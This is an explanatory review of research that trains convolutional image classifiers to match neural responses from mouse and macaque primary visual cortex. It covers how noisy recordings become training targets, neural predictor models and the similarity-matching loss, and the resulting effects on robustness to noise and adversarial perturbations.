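# Training image classifiers to match early visual cortex, and the effect on robustness and generalisation

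## What early visual cortex does and why classifiers might learn from it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "dog" or "lorry". Convolutional neural networks match or outperform people on many standard tests, but random noise that barely affects a person can ruin their accuracy, as can a much smaller change designed to fool them. Since 2019 several research groups have tried to address this by training a network on its usual task while also making its internal responses more like those of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. This extra training term is called a neural objective. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used recordings from mice, and Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by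 multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used recordings from macaques. Both groups reported networks that handle noisy images better, but it is harder to establish whether the brain data caused the improvement.

### How a convolutional classifier works

McClure and Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small, typical network on handwritten digits. Its input is a grid of 28 by 28 brightness values. The first layer holds 32 filters, each a 5 by 5 grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the 25 weights by the 25 pixels underneath, adds up the products and sets any negative total to zero. Each filter's output is a map of where its pattern occurs. For instance, a filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives large values along vertical edges that are bright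 on the left and dark on the right.

A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 block, which shrinks the maps and makes exact position matter less. The second layer applies 64 filters to the first layer's maps, so it can pick out combinations of edges, such as corners and curves. After more pooling, a layer of 200 units combines information from the whole image, and ten output units give one score per digit. Researchers call the values at any layer the network's features, or its representation of the image. The larger networks in this field, such as ResNet-18 and VGG-19, work on the same principle with more layers.

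The network turns scores into probabilities using softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. In this example, the loss is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and about 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers this loss.

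The classification loss depends only on the network's output. Training can therefore produce any inner features that give the right labels on the training images, including features that rely on fine pixel patterns that a little noise would wipe out. A neural objective narrows the range of possible features because it also scores the features themselves.

### What V1 neurons respond to

A V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field, and fires most for an edge or bar at a particular orientation within that patch. It also has a preferred spatial frequency. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across the image, so it is low for coarse shapes and high for fine texture and pixel noise. Experimenters usually measure these preferences with a Gabor patch, a set of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its borders. They vary the angle and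 spacing of the stripes to find which combination makes the neuron fire most.

The same test works on artificial neurons. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) tested networks on Gabor patches in ten orientations, ten spatial frequencies and ten phases (the phase sets where the light and dark stripes fall). They measured frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, assuming that each image spans 6.4 degrees, so 56 cycles across the image equal 8.75 cycles per degree. Many artificial neurons preferred the highest frequencies in the test, whereas relatively few cells do in the part of macaque V1 that serves central vision.

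A convolutional network applies each filter at every position, so a filter is a fair analogue of a population of V1 neurons that prefer the same feature at different locations. But V1 does not match a network's first layer exactly. Kong and colleagues best predicted macaque V1 from layers between the shallow and middle parts of the network.

The species recorded also affects what a network can learn. Macaques, like people, have a fovea, a small central region of the retina with densely packed receptors, and a large share of their V1 serves it. Macaque V1 is also the first stage of the ventral stream, a chain of areas that runs through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT) and supports object recognition. Mice have no fovea, and their acuity is more than ten times lower than a macaque's, so mouse V1 represents images much more coarsely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that mice have less sophisticated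 visual systems than primates, though vision is still one of their major senses. They chose mice because genetic tools let researchers record about 8,000 neurons at once; the macaque dataset that Kong and colleagues analysed has 166. A network trained on mouse V1 can therefore learn from many more neurons, but the mice could not see the fine detail in the photographs.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

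Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. The other two outcomes are corruption robustness and adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) gave the standard account of how they differ in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Corruption robustness is a network's average accuracy under distortions that occur in ordinary life, chosen without reference to that network. Adversarial robustness is its worst-case accuracy, measured when someone picks the most damaging change for that particular network within a small size limit.

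ImageNet-C measures average-case robustness by applying 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The types fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression), and each has five levels of severity. Networks are not supposed to be trained on these corruptions, because the benchmark tests how they handle distortions that were not in their training data.

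A network can become more accurate on corrupted images simply because it has become a better classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, from 2012, with later networks such as ResNet-50. Error on clean images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50, and a summary measure of error on corrupted images, scaled to 100 for AlexNet, fell to 76.7. But they found almost no progress in how much accuracy each network lost between clean and corrupted images. Claims of improved robustness should therefore include clean accuracy.

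An adversarial attack is a search for a small image change that makes the network misclassify. In a white-box attack the searcher has the network's gradients, which give the direction in which to nudge each pixel to do most harm. A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs, or borrows the gradients of another network. Either way "small" needs a definition, and two are common. The L2 size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. The L-infinity size is the largest single pixel difference. Take an image of four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1:

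| Change to the four pixels | L2 size | L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| +0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| +0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first two changes are equal by L2, and the first and third are equal by L-infinity. An L-infinity budget allows a small change to every pixel, while an L2 budget also allows a large change to a few pixels. The gap between the measures grows with image size. On a 32 by 32 grayscale image, shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives a change with an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 0.32. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the measure and the image size.

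Some studies limit how much an attack can change each image and report the network's remaining accuracy. Li and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that fools the network on each of 1,000 test images, and reported the median size. Both methods overestimate robustness if the attack is poor, and Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that new attacks often defeat new defences quickly.

Robustness to common perturbations does not guarantee robustness to adversarial attacks, or vice versa. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proof that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed still made predictions much steadier under everyday perturbations. A neural objective might improve either kind of robustness,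 both, or only clean accuracy.

### The co-training hypothesis and its forerunners

Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, trace the case for borrowing from the brain to 2014 work by Daniel Yamins and colleagues on convolutional networks that had not been trained on neural data. As the networks got better at recognising objects, their features got better at predicting neural activity in the primate brain. Late layers predicted IT best and middle layers predicted V4 best. Brain-Score, a later suite of benchmarks, tested the relation more broadly. According to World Wide's *Primate Vision*, the abstract of a talk on the project, a model's object categorisation performance predicts how well it matches the brain data.

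If better classification makes a network's features more brain-like, then making the features more brain-like might improve classification, or at least give the network the robustness that brains have and networks lack. *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence* (Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues, 2019) gives the reasoning. Two learners can generalise differently from identical training data because of their architecture, learning rule and other built-in features, which together determine their inductive bias. On this account, artificial networks have rather unspecific biases and often learn patterns that hold only in the training set, whereas brains generalise across drastic changes in what they see. Both Safarani and colleagues and Jain and colleagues credit this essay with the neural co-training hypothesis, which is that if a network has to predict neural responses as well as classify images,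 the shared features should take on some of the brain's bias. All five people who wrote the essay also co-authored the mouse study of the same year, so the hypothesis and its first test came from one collaboration.

Safarani and colleagues use recorded responses instead of copying the brain's wiring because, they say, nobody knows the wiring in enough detail to tell which parts of it produce robust vision. Researchers can measure responses, and a network can learn to reproduce them without having the same circuitry.

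Kong and colleagues make a more specific argument for V1, based on a theory by Carsen Stringer and colleagues. A population of neurons' responses to thousands of images can be broken down into independent patterns of joint activity, ranked by how much of the variation each one carries. In mouse V1, the nth pattern carries variance roughly proportional to 1/n, so the tenth carries about a tenth as much as the first. According to the theory, if variance fell off more slowly than this, tiny changes in the image could cause unbounded changes in the response. Kong and colleagues found a similar rate of decline in macaque V1, though 166 neurons are few for this purpose, and a slower decline in artificial networks. On this view, V1 responds more smoothly to changes in the image than classifiers do.

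Other properties of V1 count against the hypothesis. Jain and colleagues describe V1 as highly sensitive to slight changes in the image because its neurons respond to simple edges and bars. Li and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial image and its original look the same to an observer, so their neural representations are probably close too. That seems plausible for the later areas, nearer to recognition, but less obviously true of V1, since later areas could discard a difference that V1 still registers. The hypothesis requires a fair amount of the brain's robustness to be present already in V1, but whether this is true is still an open empirical question.

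Two earlier projects had already developed most of the methods. In one, McClure and Kriegeskorte trained a "student" network to match a "teacher" in how far apart it placed its representations of pairs of images. The training minimised the squared difference between the two sets of distances, alongside the ordinary classification loss. They preferred this to having the student predict each of the teacher's units, because prediction needs a separate weight for every combination of student unit and measured response. Some of the later V1 studies also match similarities between images, while others predict responses.

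Their teacher was another artificial network, and they left brain data for future work. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, the method cut test error from 30.68% to 28.77%. But a network with no teacher, given extra supervision at its inner layers from the class labels alone, reached 29.46%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Since extra supervision alone gave well over half of the gain, a study that uses a real brain as teacher has to rule out that its own gain comes from the extra training signal rather than from the brain data.

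Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2017), in *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, used recordings from a human brain to train image classifiers. One person viewed 1,386 photographs in an fMRI scanner, which tracks neural activity indirectly through blood flow. The researchers used activity in seven higher visual regions to estimate how clearly the person's brain marked each image as belonging to a category, such as animals. They then trained a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, with heavier penalties for mistakes on images whose category seemed clearer in the brain activity. For example, a penalty of 0.5 rose to 0.9 for an image with a brain-derived weight of 0.8. Accuracy improved significantly for all four object categories, and improved more with a hand-designed description of edges than with features from a convolutional network. The brain data changed how much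 each image counted in training but did not change the features. The recordings came from areas well beyond V1, and the test images were undistorted. The experiment therefore supports the idea that brain recordings can carry information useful to a classifier, but has little bearing on whether V1-like features confer robustness.

### From correlation to cause

The evidence closest to that claim is again a comparison across networks. Dapello, Marques and colleagues observed in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020) that networks with a hidden layer that better matches primate V1 resist adversarial attacks better. This correlation is not enough to conclude that making a network more like V1 will make it more robust, because at least two other explanations fit it equally well.

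Robustness may produce the resemblance to V1. Kong and colleagues examined networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network but no neural data. These networks predicted macaque V1 responses better than ordinary ones did. Their preferred spatial frequencies also moved slightly closer to those of macaque cells. The similarity score rose from 0.763 to 0.817 for one architecture and from 0.771 to 0.790 for another, with standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.04.

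A third property may instead produce both robustness and similarity to V1. Suppose a network relies on coarse shapes and discards fine detail. Pixel noise will disturb it less, and it will also look more like V1, where few cells prefer fine detail. Training a second network to match V1 in some other respect, such as its mix of preferred orientations, might then do nothing for robustness. If the reliance on coarse shapes is what makes the first network robust, engineers could produce it by blurring the training images, without any neural recordings.

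Telling these explanations apart requires training the same architecture with and without an added objective that imposes the resemblance, then comparing the two networks. This comparison shows only whether the added objective had an effect. A shuffled control tests whether that effect depends on what V1 encodes about images. It assigns the neural targets to the wrong images, which preserves their overall statistics but breaks their relation to what the animal saw. If the shuffled targets help as much as the real ones, the benefit doesn't depend on that relation. If the real targets help more, the recordings contributed something specific to the images, though it could still be a simple property, such as a preference for coarse structure, that a network could acquire more easily in another way.

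## Turning noisy neural recordings into a training target

A neural objective needs a target for the network to match, either each neuron's response to an image or a measure of how similar V1's responses to two images are. Recordings give only noisy estimates of these targets, because a V1 neuron fires differently each time the same image appears. The V1 studies mainly use three sets of recordings, which differ in the number of neurons and images and in how researchers separated the response to the image from trial-to-trial variability.

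### Three sets of recordings

Li and colleagues recorded mouse V1 with two-photon imaging, in which a laser microscope tracks about 8,000 neurons at once using a fluorescent marker that brightens when a neuron is active. A holder kept each mouse's head still, but the animal could run on a treadmill while photographs from ImageNet appeared for half a second each. In a session, the mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times. The researchers shrank each photograph to 64 by 36 pixels and converted it to grayscale because mice are not sensitive to the colours that matter in human vision.

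Safarani and colleagues recorded from V1 in two awake macaques, using a thin probe with 32 channels. Over 32 sessions they collected 458 neurons, or about 14 per session. Each image appeared for 120 milliseconds, and the response was the number of spikes a neuron fired between 40 and 160 milliseconds after the image came on. The monkey had to keep its gaze on a central spot, and the trial stopped if it looked away. Of the 24,075 images, 75 served as a test set and were shown 40 to 50 times in every session. This left time in a session for at most about half of the other 24,000, so no neuron was recorded for all of them. The paper's appendix gives two different ranges for how far the neurons' receptive fields lay from the centre of gaze, 1 to 4 degrees and about 4 to 6 degrees. The difference matters because V1 resolves less detail further from the centre of gaze.

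Ruben Coen-Cagli and colleagues published the third set, recordings from anaesthetised macaques, in 2015. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues used the data from all three animals and ten sessions in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022). An electrode grid in V1 recorded about 100 neurons at a time while 956 images appeared 20 times each, for 100 milliseconds per showing. The images included 270 natural images and static gratings (regular striped patterns).

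| | Mouse | Awake macaque | Anaesthetised macaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 8,000 at once | 458 over 32 sessions | about 100 at once, ten sessions |
| Different images | 5,100 | 24,075 | 956 |
| Images with planned repeats | 100, ten times each | 75, 40 to 50 times per session | all, 20 times each |
| Image time per session | 50 minutes | about 30 minutes | about 32 minutes |

The last row follows from the number and length of the presentations. In all three experiments, each session had between half an hour and an hour of viewing time, so showing more images meant repeating each one fewer times. If Li and colleagues had shown every photograph 20 times, they would have had time for only 300 photographs.

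### Why a single response is a poor target

A hypothetical neuron fires 8 spikes on average to one image and 12 to another. Its signal variance is the variance of these two averages, which is 4. Its response to either image also varies between presentations, with a variance of 16, or a standard deviation of 4 spikes. On a single presentation of each, the first image could easily produce 12 spikes and the second 8, which would reverse their order.

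Noise also distorts comparisons between images. To measure how similar two images are to V1, Li and colleagues subtracted the population's average response from the response to each image, scaled each result to length 1 and took the dot product, which gives the cosine similarity. An image compared with itself should give 1, but in a large population of neurons like the one above, two presentations of the same image would give only about 0.2. This is because, before scaling, each neuron's signal adds 4 to the dot product, while its signal and noise together add 20 to the squared length of each response. Noise shrinks the similarities between different images in the same proportion, which makes real differences between pairs hard to detect.

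Li and colleagues first gave reliable neurons more influence. They used the 100 repeated images to estimate each neuron's signal variance, σ², and its noise variance, η², which is the variance across repeats of the same image, averaged over images. They then multiplied the neuron's responses by w = σ/η. The neuron above has σ = 2 and η = 4, so its weight is 0.5. A neuron with the same signal variance and a noise variance of 1 has a weight of 2. Cosine similarity multiplies a neuron's response to one image by its response to the other, so the weight is squared and the more reliable neuron counts 16 times as much as the noisier one.

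This remedy has limits. An average over ten presentations still contains a tenth of the noise variance, so by this formula a neuron that did not respond to the images would still get a weight of about 0.32. Weighting also can't help much if most neurons are noisy. But it does address a weakness of plain similarity matching. Pirlot and colleagues point out that an earlier macaque study by Callie Federer and colleagues weighted all recorded neurons equally, so unreliable neurons could obscure usable signals.

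Even with the weights, single presentations gave poor similarity estimates. For the 100 repeated images, Li and colleagues calculated a reference similarity for each pair by averaging over every combination of repeats. Similarities from single presentations correlated with this reference at only 0.39, sharing about 15% of its variance. The correlation is also slightly inflated, because the average included the single presentations.

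The choice of neurons mattered much less than the noise. The similarity between two images varied far less between scans, even across different animals and days, than between repeats within a scan. A different sample of mouse V1 neurons would therefore give much the same target if researchers could remove the noise. Li and colleagues averaged their final similarity matrix over eight scans.

### How a neural predictor removes the noise

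A neural predictor is a separate network that learns from the recordings to estimate each neuron's response to an image. It trains on thousands of images, most of them paired with one noisy response per neuron. The noise is unrelated to the image, so a predictor that doesn't memorise its training data can at best estimate the average response to images with similar features. It gets this average by pooling over many such images, rather than by repeating one image many times as an experimenter would.

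Li and colleagues used a small convolutional network with three layers, followed by a linear readout that estimates each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the last layer's features. Each neuron has its own weights, but all the neurons share the features, so the network learns them from thousands of neurons and has far more data than any single neuron could provide.

The predictor also received the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed. Eye movements change which part of the photograph falls on a given receptive field, and V1 activity also varies with the mouse's state. These measurements let the predictor account for some of the variation through behaviour instead of the image. Safarani and colleagues limited eye movements during recording by requiring their awake monkeys to hold their gaze.

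For the final target, Li and colleagues multiplied each predicted response by w and by a second weight, v, the correlation between the neuron's predicted and recorded responses. The predictions for a neuron with a w of 0.5 and a v of 0.4 would be scaled by 0.2. Those for the unresponsive neuron with a w of 0.32 would be scaled to nearly zero, because nothing about the image would predict its firing and its v would be close to zero.

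The predicted similarities correlated with the reference values at 0.73, compared with 0.39 for similarities from single presentations. The predicted similarities also covered a wider range, as expected if the predictor removed noise that pulls similarities towards zero. The researchers kept the 100 repeated images for evaluation, setting the weights and illustration. They trained the classifier on the predicted similarities of the other 5,000 images, which form about 12.5 million pairs. The mice saw each of these images only once, so the researchers could not check the predictions against an average over repeats. The 0.73 correlation is therefore indirect evidence of the training target's quality.

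Safarani and colleagues trained their predictor on the monkeys' recorded responses, then used it to predict responses to the 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. No animal had seen these images. The predictions gave every image a noise-free target for each of the 458 neurons, so the network could learn both tasks from the same images, with equal amounts of data for each.

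The researchers chose this predictor's input resolution, in pixels per degree of the monkey's visual field, partly by its effect on classification. They fitted early network layers to the neurons at several resolutions, froze those layers and trained the rest to classify. Lower resolutions gave better classification, and they settled on 14 pixels per degree as the best compromise between fitting the neurons and classifying images. The training target was therefore shaped partly by classification performance as well as by V1 recordings. Their shuffled control used responses from the same predictor, so this choice can't by itself explain a difference between real and shuffled targets.

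Pirlot and colleagues didn't need a predictor because they could average the responses to 20 repeats of each image. For the made-up neuron, this cuts the noise variance from 16 to 0.8 and raises the expected similarity of an image to itself from 0.2 to about 0.83. They reduced each session's averages to the 80 patterns of joint activity that accounted for the most variation, then joined the ten sessions to get 800 numbers per image. This treats neurons from different animals as one population. The target is computed from the recordings without an artificial network, but it covers less than a hundredth as many images as the predicted responses to Tiny ImageNet.

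### Real and predicted responses compared

Both studies that used predictors also trained classifiers on the original recordings. Li and colleagues replaced the predicted similarities with similarities from single presentations and tested the classifier on photographs with added random noise. Once the noise was visible, it did better than a network with no neural objective, but it improved less than the network trained on predicted similarities. They attributed the difference to the variability of the recordings, which is plausible given the correlations of 0.39 and 0.73, though the predictor also corrected for behaviour and imposed its own structure on the responses. They did not test the classifier trained on single presentations against adversarial attacks.

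Safarani and colleagues report the comparison as a robustness score, which measures accuracy on corrupted images relative to a baseline of 100%. The score was 109% after training with real macaque responses, 118% with predicted responses, and 98% with shuffled predicted responses. Each score comes from three training runs.

The extra nine points could reflect both the removal of noise and a difference in the images the two networks learned from. The network with real responses had 24,000 images for its neural task, all from the monkey experiment and none specifically from Tiny ImageNet. The network with predicted responses had 100,000, the same ones it was learning to classify. Safarani and colleagues suggest that both the images and the denoising contributed. Running the predictor on only the 24,000 images from the experiment would have separated the two effects, because the real and predicted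 targets would then have differed only in how they represented the responses.

Still, the network trained with real responses got half of the improvement without any predictor, which suggests that the predictor did not create the whole effect. A shuffled control for the real responses would have strengthened this evidence, since the published control used only predicted responses.

### The teacher is also a convolutional network

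A classifier trained on predicted responses learns directly from another artificial network, whose outputs depend on its architecture and regularisation as well as on the recordings. Those design choices matter most where the recordings provide the least information, as with images that no animal has seen. In the macaque study, the predictor and the classifier were variants of the same network, VGG-19, with the neural readout attached at the same layer. The classifier might therefore have learned a helpful property of the predictor that macaque V1 does not share.

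Another experiment by Safarani and colleagues shows that this kind of transfer is possible. They trained a network on distorted images, fitted a readout from its features to the monkeys' V1 responses, and used the readout's predictions of those responses as targets for a new network. The new network became more robust even though it was trained only on clean images. They ran this experiment to show that the training method could transfer robustness at all, but it also shows that a teacher can pass on properties that did not come from the brain, in this case robustness learned from distorted images.

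A good prediction score does not rule this out. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) compared eight predictors of mouse V1 that shared their training data and objective but processed images with different architectures. Two of them predicted neural responses almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. The researchers then froze each network and trained a simple readout to identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had. The readout was correct 77.6% of the time with one of these two networks and 61.4% with the other (chance was 12.5%). The same two networks performed almost identically in a test of detecting faint targets. Across all eight, networks that predicted neurons better also tended to give better readouts, so the score is informative. However, these tests used the networks' internal features, whereas a classifier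 trained on a predictor learns only from its outputs, which might differ less.

The risk grows when the predictor starts from a network that has already learned something else. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) predicts macaque V1 responses using the first layer of ConvNeXt, an existing vision network, adjusted to fit the recordings. For V4, it keeps the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fixed and fits only a linear readout to the neurons. This is a reasonable way to study what neurons respond to, but if someone used the V4 model to teach a classifier and the classifier resisted attacks, the adversarial training would be the obvious explanation.

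The predictor may also be useful because it captures simple image structure. According to *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024), the similarity matrix from Li and colleagues' predictor has the same broad structure as one calculated from the pixels. V1 might organise images this way, or pixel-like similarities might be easiest for a small network to learn, and it loses whatever else the neurons encode. The predictor's correlation of 0.73 with recorded similarities doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

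Shuffling the predicted responses can't show whether the benefit comes from V1 or from the predictor's own biases, because it breaks the link between each image and the predictor's output in either case. Li and colleagues ran a more relevant control, in which the target similarities came from a layer of VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. This target helped less than the neural one, so matching just any convolutional network is not enough. But VGG-19 is very different from a three-layer predictor. A closer control would keep the predictor's design and training procedure and fit it to something other than V1, such as the responses of artificial neurons.

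### Larger predictive models of mouse visual cortex

Much better predictors have appeared since these experiments. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained the shared core of their model on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice, using more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video. The core extracts visual features, two other modules handle eye position and behaviour, and a readout converts the features into each neuron's response. To model a new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and fitted only the other parts. With less than 30 minutes of recordings, the resulting model reached an accuracy that models trained from scratch exceeded only with more than an hour of recordings.

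The model also predicted responses to static photographs, moving dots and striped patches, although it was trained only on natural video. A model used to train a classifier would need this ability, because the classifier's training images differ from those the animals saw. Removing either the eye-position module or the behaviour module lowered the model's accuracy by less than 3%. If the same holds for the older mouse predictor, most of its benefit probably came from averaging out noise, and less from correcting for the animal's movements.

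Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, used far more data, from over 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice across 323 sessions. Their model beat the winning entries on the main tracks of the 2022 and 2023 Sensorium competitions, which are public contests in predicting mouse visual responses. Its correlation with individual responses was 0.37 against the winner's 0.33 in 2022, and 0.33 against 0.29 in 2023. These values look low because individual responses include trial-to-trial noise, and no model can predict all of that from the image. Accuracy kept rising with more recordings, but increasing model size beyond 80 million parameters brought little further gain. The researchers conclude that data is the limit, though they note that 60,000 neurons from eight mice already give high accuracy.

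Recordings with more images would help a similarity target too. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* recorded 29,608 V1 neurons across six mice while showing them between 32,440 and 52,868 natural images, at least six times as many as Li and colleagues had.

No published study appears to have used either of the large mouse models to train an image classifier. Wang and colleagues applied theirs to anatomy, where it helped to predict cell types and the connections between neurons. Willeke and colleagues tested theirs on predicting neural activity and decoding behaviour. Fabian Sinz and Andreas Tolias co-authored both of these papers as well as the original mouse and macaque co-training studies, so a lack of contact between the fields doesn't explain the gap. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) raises the possibility of using robust models of the brain as classifiers, but its simulations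 use a robust artificial network in place of the brain, partly because such a network can supply unlimited data. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) does train classifiers on neural data, but it takes its targets from human visual areas.

A larger predictor would reduce the noise in the target, but the target could still carry the teacher's own biases. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined the internal representations of Wang and colleagues' model and found that it processes stimuli differently from the mouse, which makes it only a "partial digital twin". OmniMouse makes some of its best predictions when it also has the activity of other neurons from the same moment, but no such activity exists for a photograph that no mouse has seen. To use it as a teacher, researchers would have to predict from the image alone, or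 assume a fixed pupil size and running speed.

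## Matching the similarity structure of mouse visual cortex

Li and colleagues had a mostly denoised table of how similar mouse V1's responses were for each pair of 5,000 photographs. To train a classifier to match this table, they added a penalty to the ordinary training loss. The penalty grows when the network represents two photographs as similar but V1 responds to them differently, or vice versa. Their main network was ResNet-18, which has 17 convolutional layers followed by one layer that produces the class scores. They trained it to classify grayscale versions of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries.

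### The two parts of the loss

The total loss is

L = L_task + α L_similarity

L_task is the cross-entropy loss on CIFAR-10. L_similarity measures how far the network's similarities are from V1's, and α sets the weight of that term. With α at 0, the network trains on classification alone. The main experiments used an α of 20.

A layer of the network and a population of neurons have different numbers of units, and nobody knows which unit should correspond to which neuron. Comparing similarities avoids the problem, because each system gives a single number for each pair of photographs however many units it has. To get the network's number, the researchers listed all of a layer's outputs for photograph i as one long vector, f_i, and did the same for photograph j. They then calculated the cosine similarity as they had for the neurons, after subtracting the average vector over all photographs,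 f̄:

S_CNN = (f_i − f̄) · (f_j − f̄) / (‖f_i − f̄‖ ‖f_j − f̄‖)

Subtracting the average removes what all photographs have in common. Suppose a layer has two units that each have an average output of 4. One photograph gives outputs of 6 and 4, and another gives 4 and 6. Their raw cosine similarity is 0.92 because both photographs drive both units. After subtraction, the outputs become (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a similarity of 0, which better reflects that each photograph raises a different unit above its average.

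The penalty for the pair is

L_similarity = [arctanh(S_CNN) − arctanh(S_neural)]²

The function arctanh(x) equals half the natural logarithm of (1 + x)/(1 − x). It barely changes values near zero but stretches those near −1 or 1 towards minus or plus infinity. Li and colleagues borrowed it from statistics, where it is known as Fisher's transform and is applied to correlation coefficients. An estimated correlation has a smaller sampling error near 1 than near 0, so the same gap between two correlations is stronger evidence of a real difference near 1. The transform makes the sampling error roughly equal across the scale. It changes little when similarities aren't extreme, so the loss is then close to centred kernel alignment, a common measure of how alike two representations are.

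Three hypothetical pairs show how the penalty behaves:

| Network similarity | V1 similarity | Plain squared difference | L_similarity | Penalty at α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 1.47 | 29 |

In the first row, arctanh(0.6) is 0.693 and arctanh(0.2) is 0.203. The difference is 0.490, and its square is 0.24. For comparison, a network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3, so this one mismatch adds about twice as much loss as guessing on the classification task. The third pair also differs by 0.4 in plain similarity, but its penalty is six times larger because the values are higher.

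Once the first pair's gap shrinks to 0.1, as in the second row, its penalty is about the same as the cross-entropy loss on an image whose correct class gets a probability of 80%. The neural objective can therefore dominate while the network's similarities are far off, then have less influence as they improve. These values are only a rough guide to influence, though, because training updates depend on the slope of each term rather than its value.

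### Which layer has to match

V1 is an early visual area, but there is no principled way to decide in advance which layer of a network it corresponds to. Li and colleagues left the choice to the training process. They calculated a similarity at five evenly spaced convolutional layers (1, 5, 9, 13 and 17) and combined them as a weighted average:

S_CNN = γ₁S₁ + γ₅S₅ + γ₉S₉ + γ₁₃S₁₃ + γ₁₇S₁₇

The weights γ come from a softmax, so they are always positive and add up to 1. All five start at 0.2, and training adjusts them along with the network's filters. If they didn't have to add up to 1, training could have shrunk them all towards zero, making the combined similarity nearly zero for every pair regardless of the features.

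In practice the weights usually collapsed onto a single layer. The researchers attribute this to competition between the layers. A layer that fits the target slightly better gains weight, and training then adjusts that layer more strongly towards the target, which improves its fit further. The layer that ends up with the weight is usually the one that is easiest to adjust, and it can differ between runs with different random starting values.

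Layer 5, at the end of the first group of layers after the input, won most often, including every run with α at 2 or 4. With α at 8 or 16, either layer 5 or layer 9 won, and runs at 32 split evenly between layers 1 and 5. Layers 13 and 17 never won. Each setting had only two or three runs, so the researchers say more simulations are needed to be sure of the pattern.

One would expect an early layer to match V1, and Kong and colleagues also found that layers between the shallow and middle ones best predicted macaque V1. But the choice of layer is weak evidence that layer 5 and V1 perform the same function. The target similarities came from a neural predictor with three convolutional layers, so an early part of another convolutional network would probably reproduce them most easily, whatever the recordings contained.

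The collapse also limits how much of the network the neural objective shapes directly. If the collapse is onto layer 5, the objective does not directly shape the twelve convolutional layers above it. Those layers may still benefit, because they receive only layer 5's output and so are unaffected by noise that earlier layers have removed. However, they can amplify any noise that remains.

### Two streams of images

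The network learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, but the mice had seen photographs from ImageNet. Training therefore alternated between batches of CIFAR-10 images, used to calculate the classification loss, and batches of paired ImageNet photographs, used without their labels to compare the network's similarities with the stored neural ones. Both losses then helped adjust the same convolutional filters. The two sets of images could differ in size because a filter can slide across an image of any size, and only the final classification layer requires a fixed image size.

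This arrangement lets researchers reuse one set of recordings with any labelled dataset, but the neural objective affects CIFAR-10 classification only indirectly. A network could in principle learn filters that reproduce V1's similarities on ImageNet photographs but do not help it classify the small images in CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues trained each network for 40 passes through the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and used the same number of images to match neural similarity. This comes to about two million images, or one million pairs. Each of the 5,000 photographs appeared about 400 times, but each network was trained on less than a tenth of the 12.5 million possible pairs. The second stream of images roughly doubled the training time, to about 4.5 hours on one graphics card. At test time the network is an ordinary ResNet-18 and needs no extra computation.

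### Accuracy on noisy images

To test robustness, Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, changing each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The published noise levels range from 0 to 0.08. The paper does not define the unit, but it is probably the standard deviation of the noise as a fraction of the full brightness range. At the highest level, the baseline classified about 20% of images correctly and the network trained with neural similarities about 50%, averaged over five training runs. Random guessing would get 10% right.

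On clean images, the network with the neural objective did slightly worse than the baseline. The paper calls this a small sacrifice but gives no figure, and its abstract describes clean performance as preserved. The lower accuracy rules out the explanation that the network resisted noise only because it was a better classifier overall.

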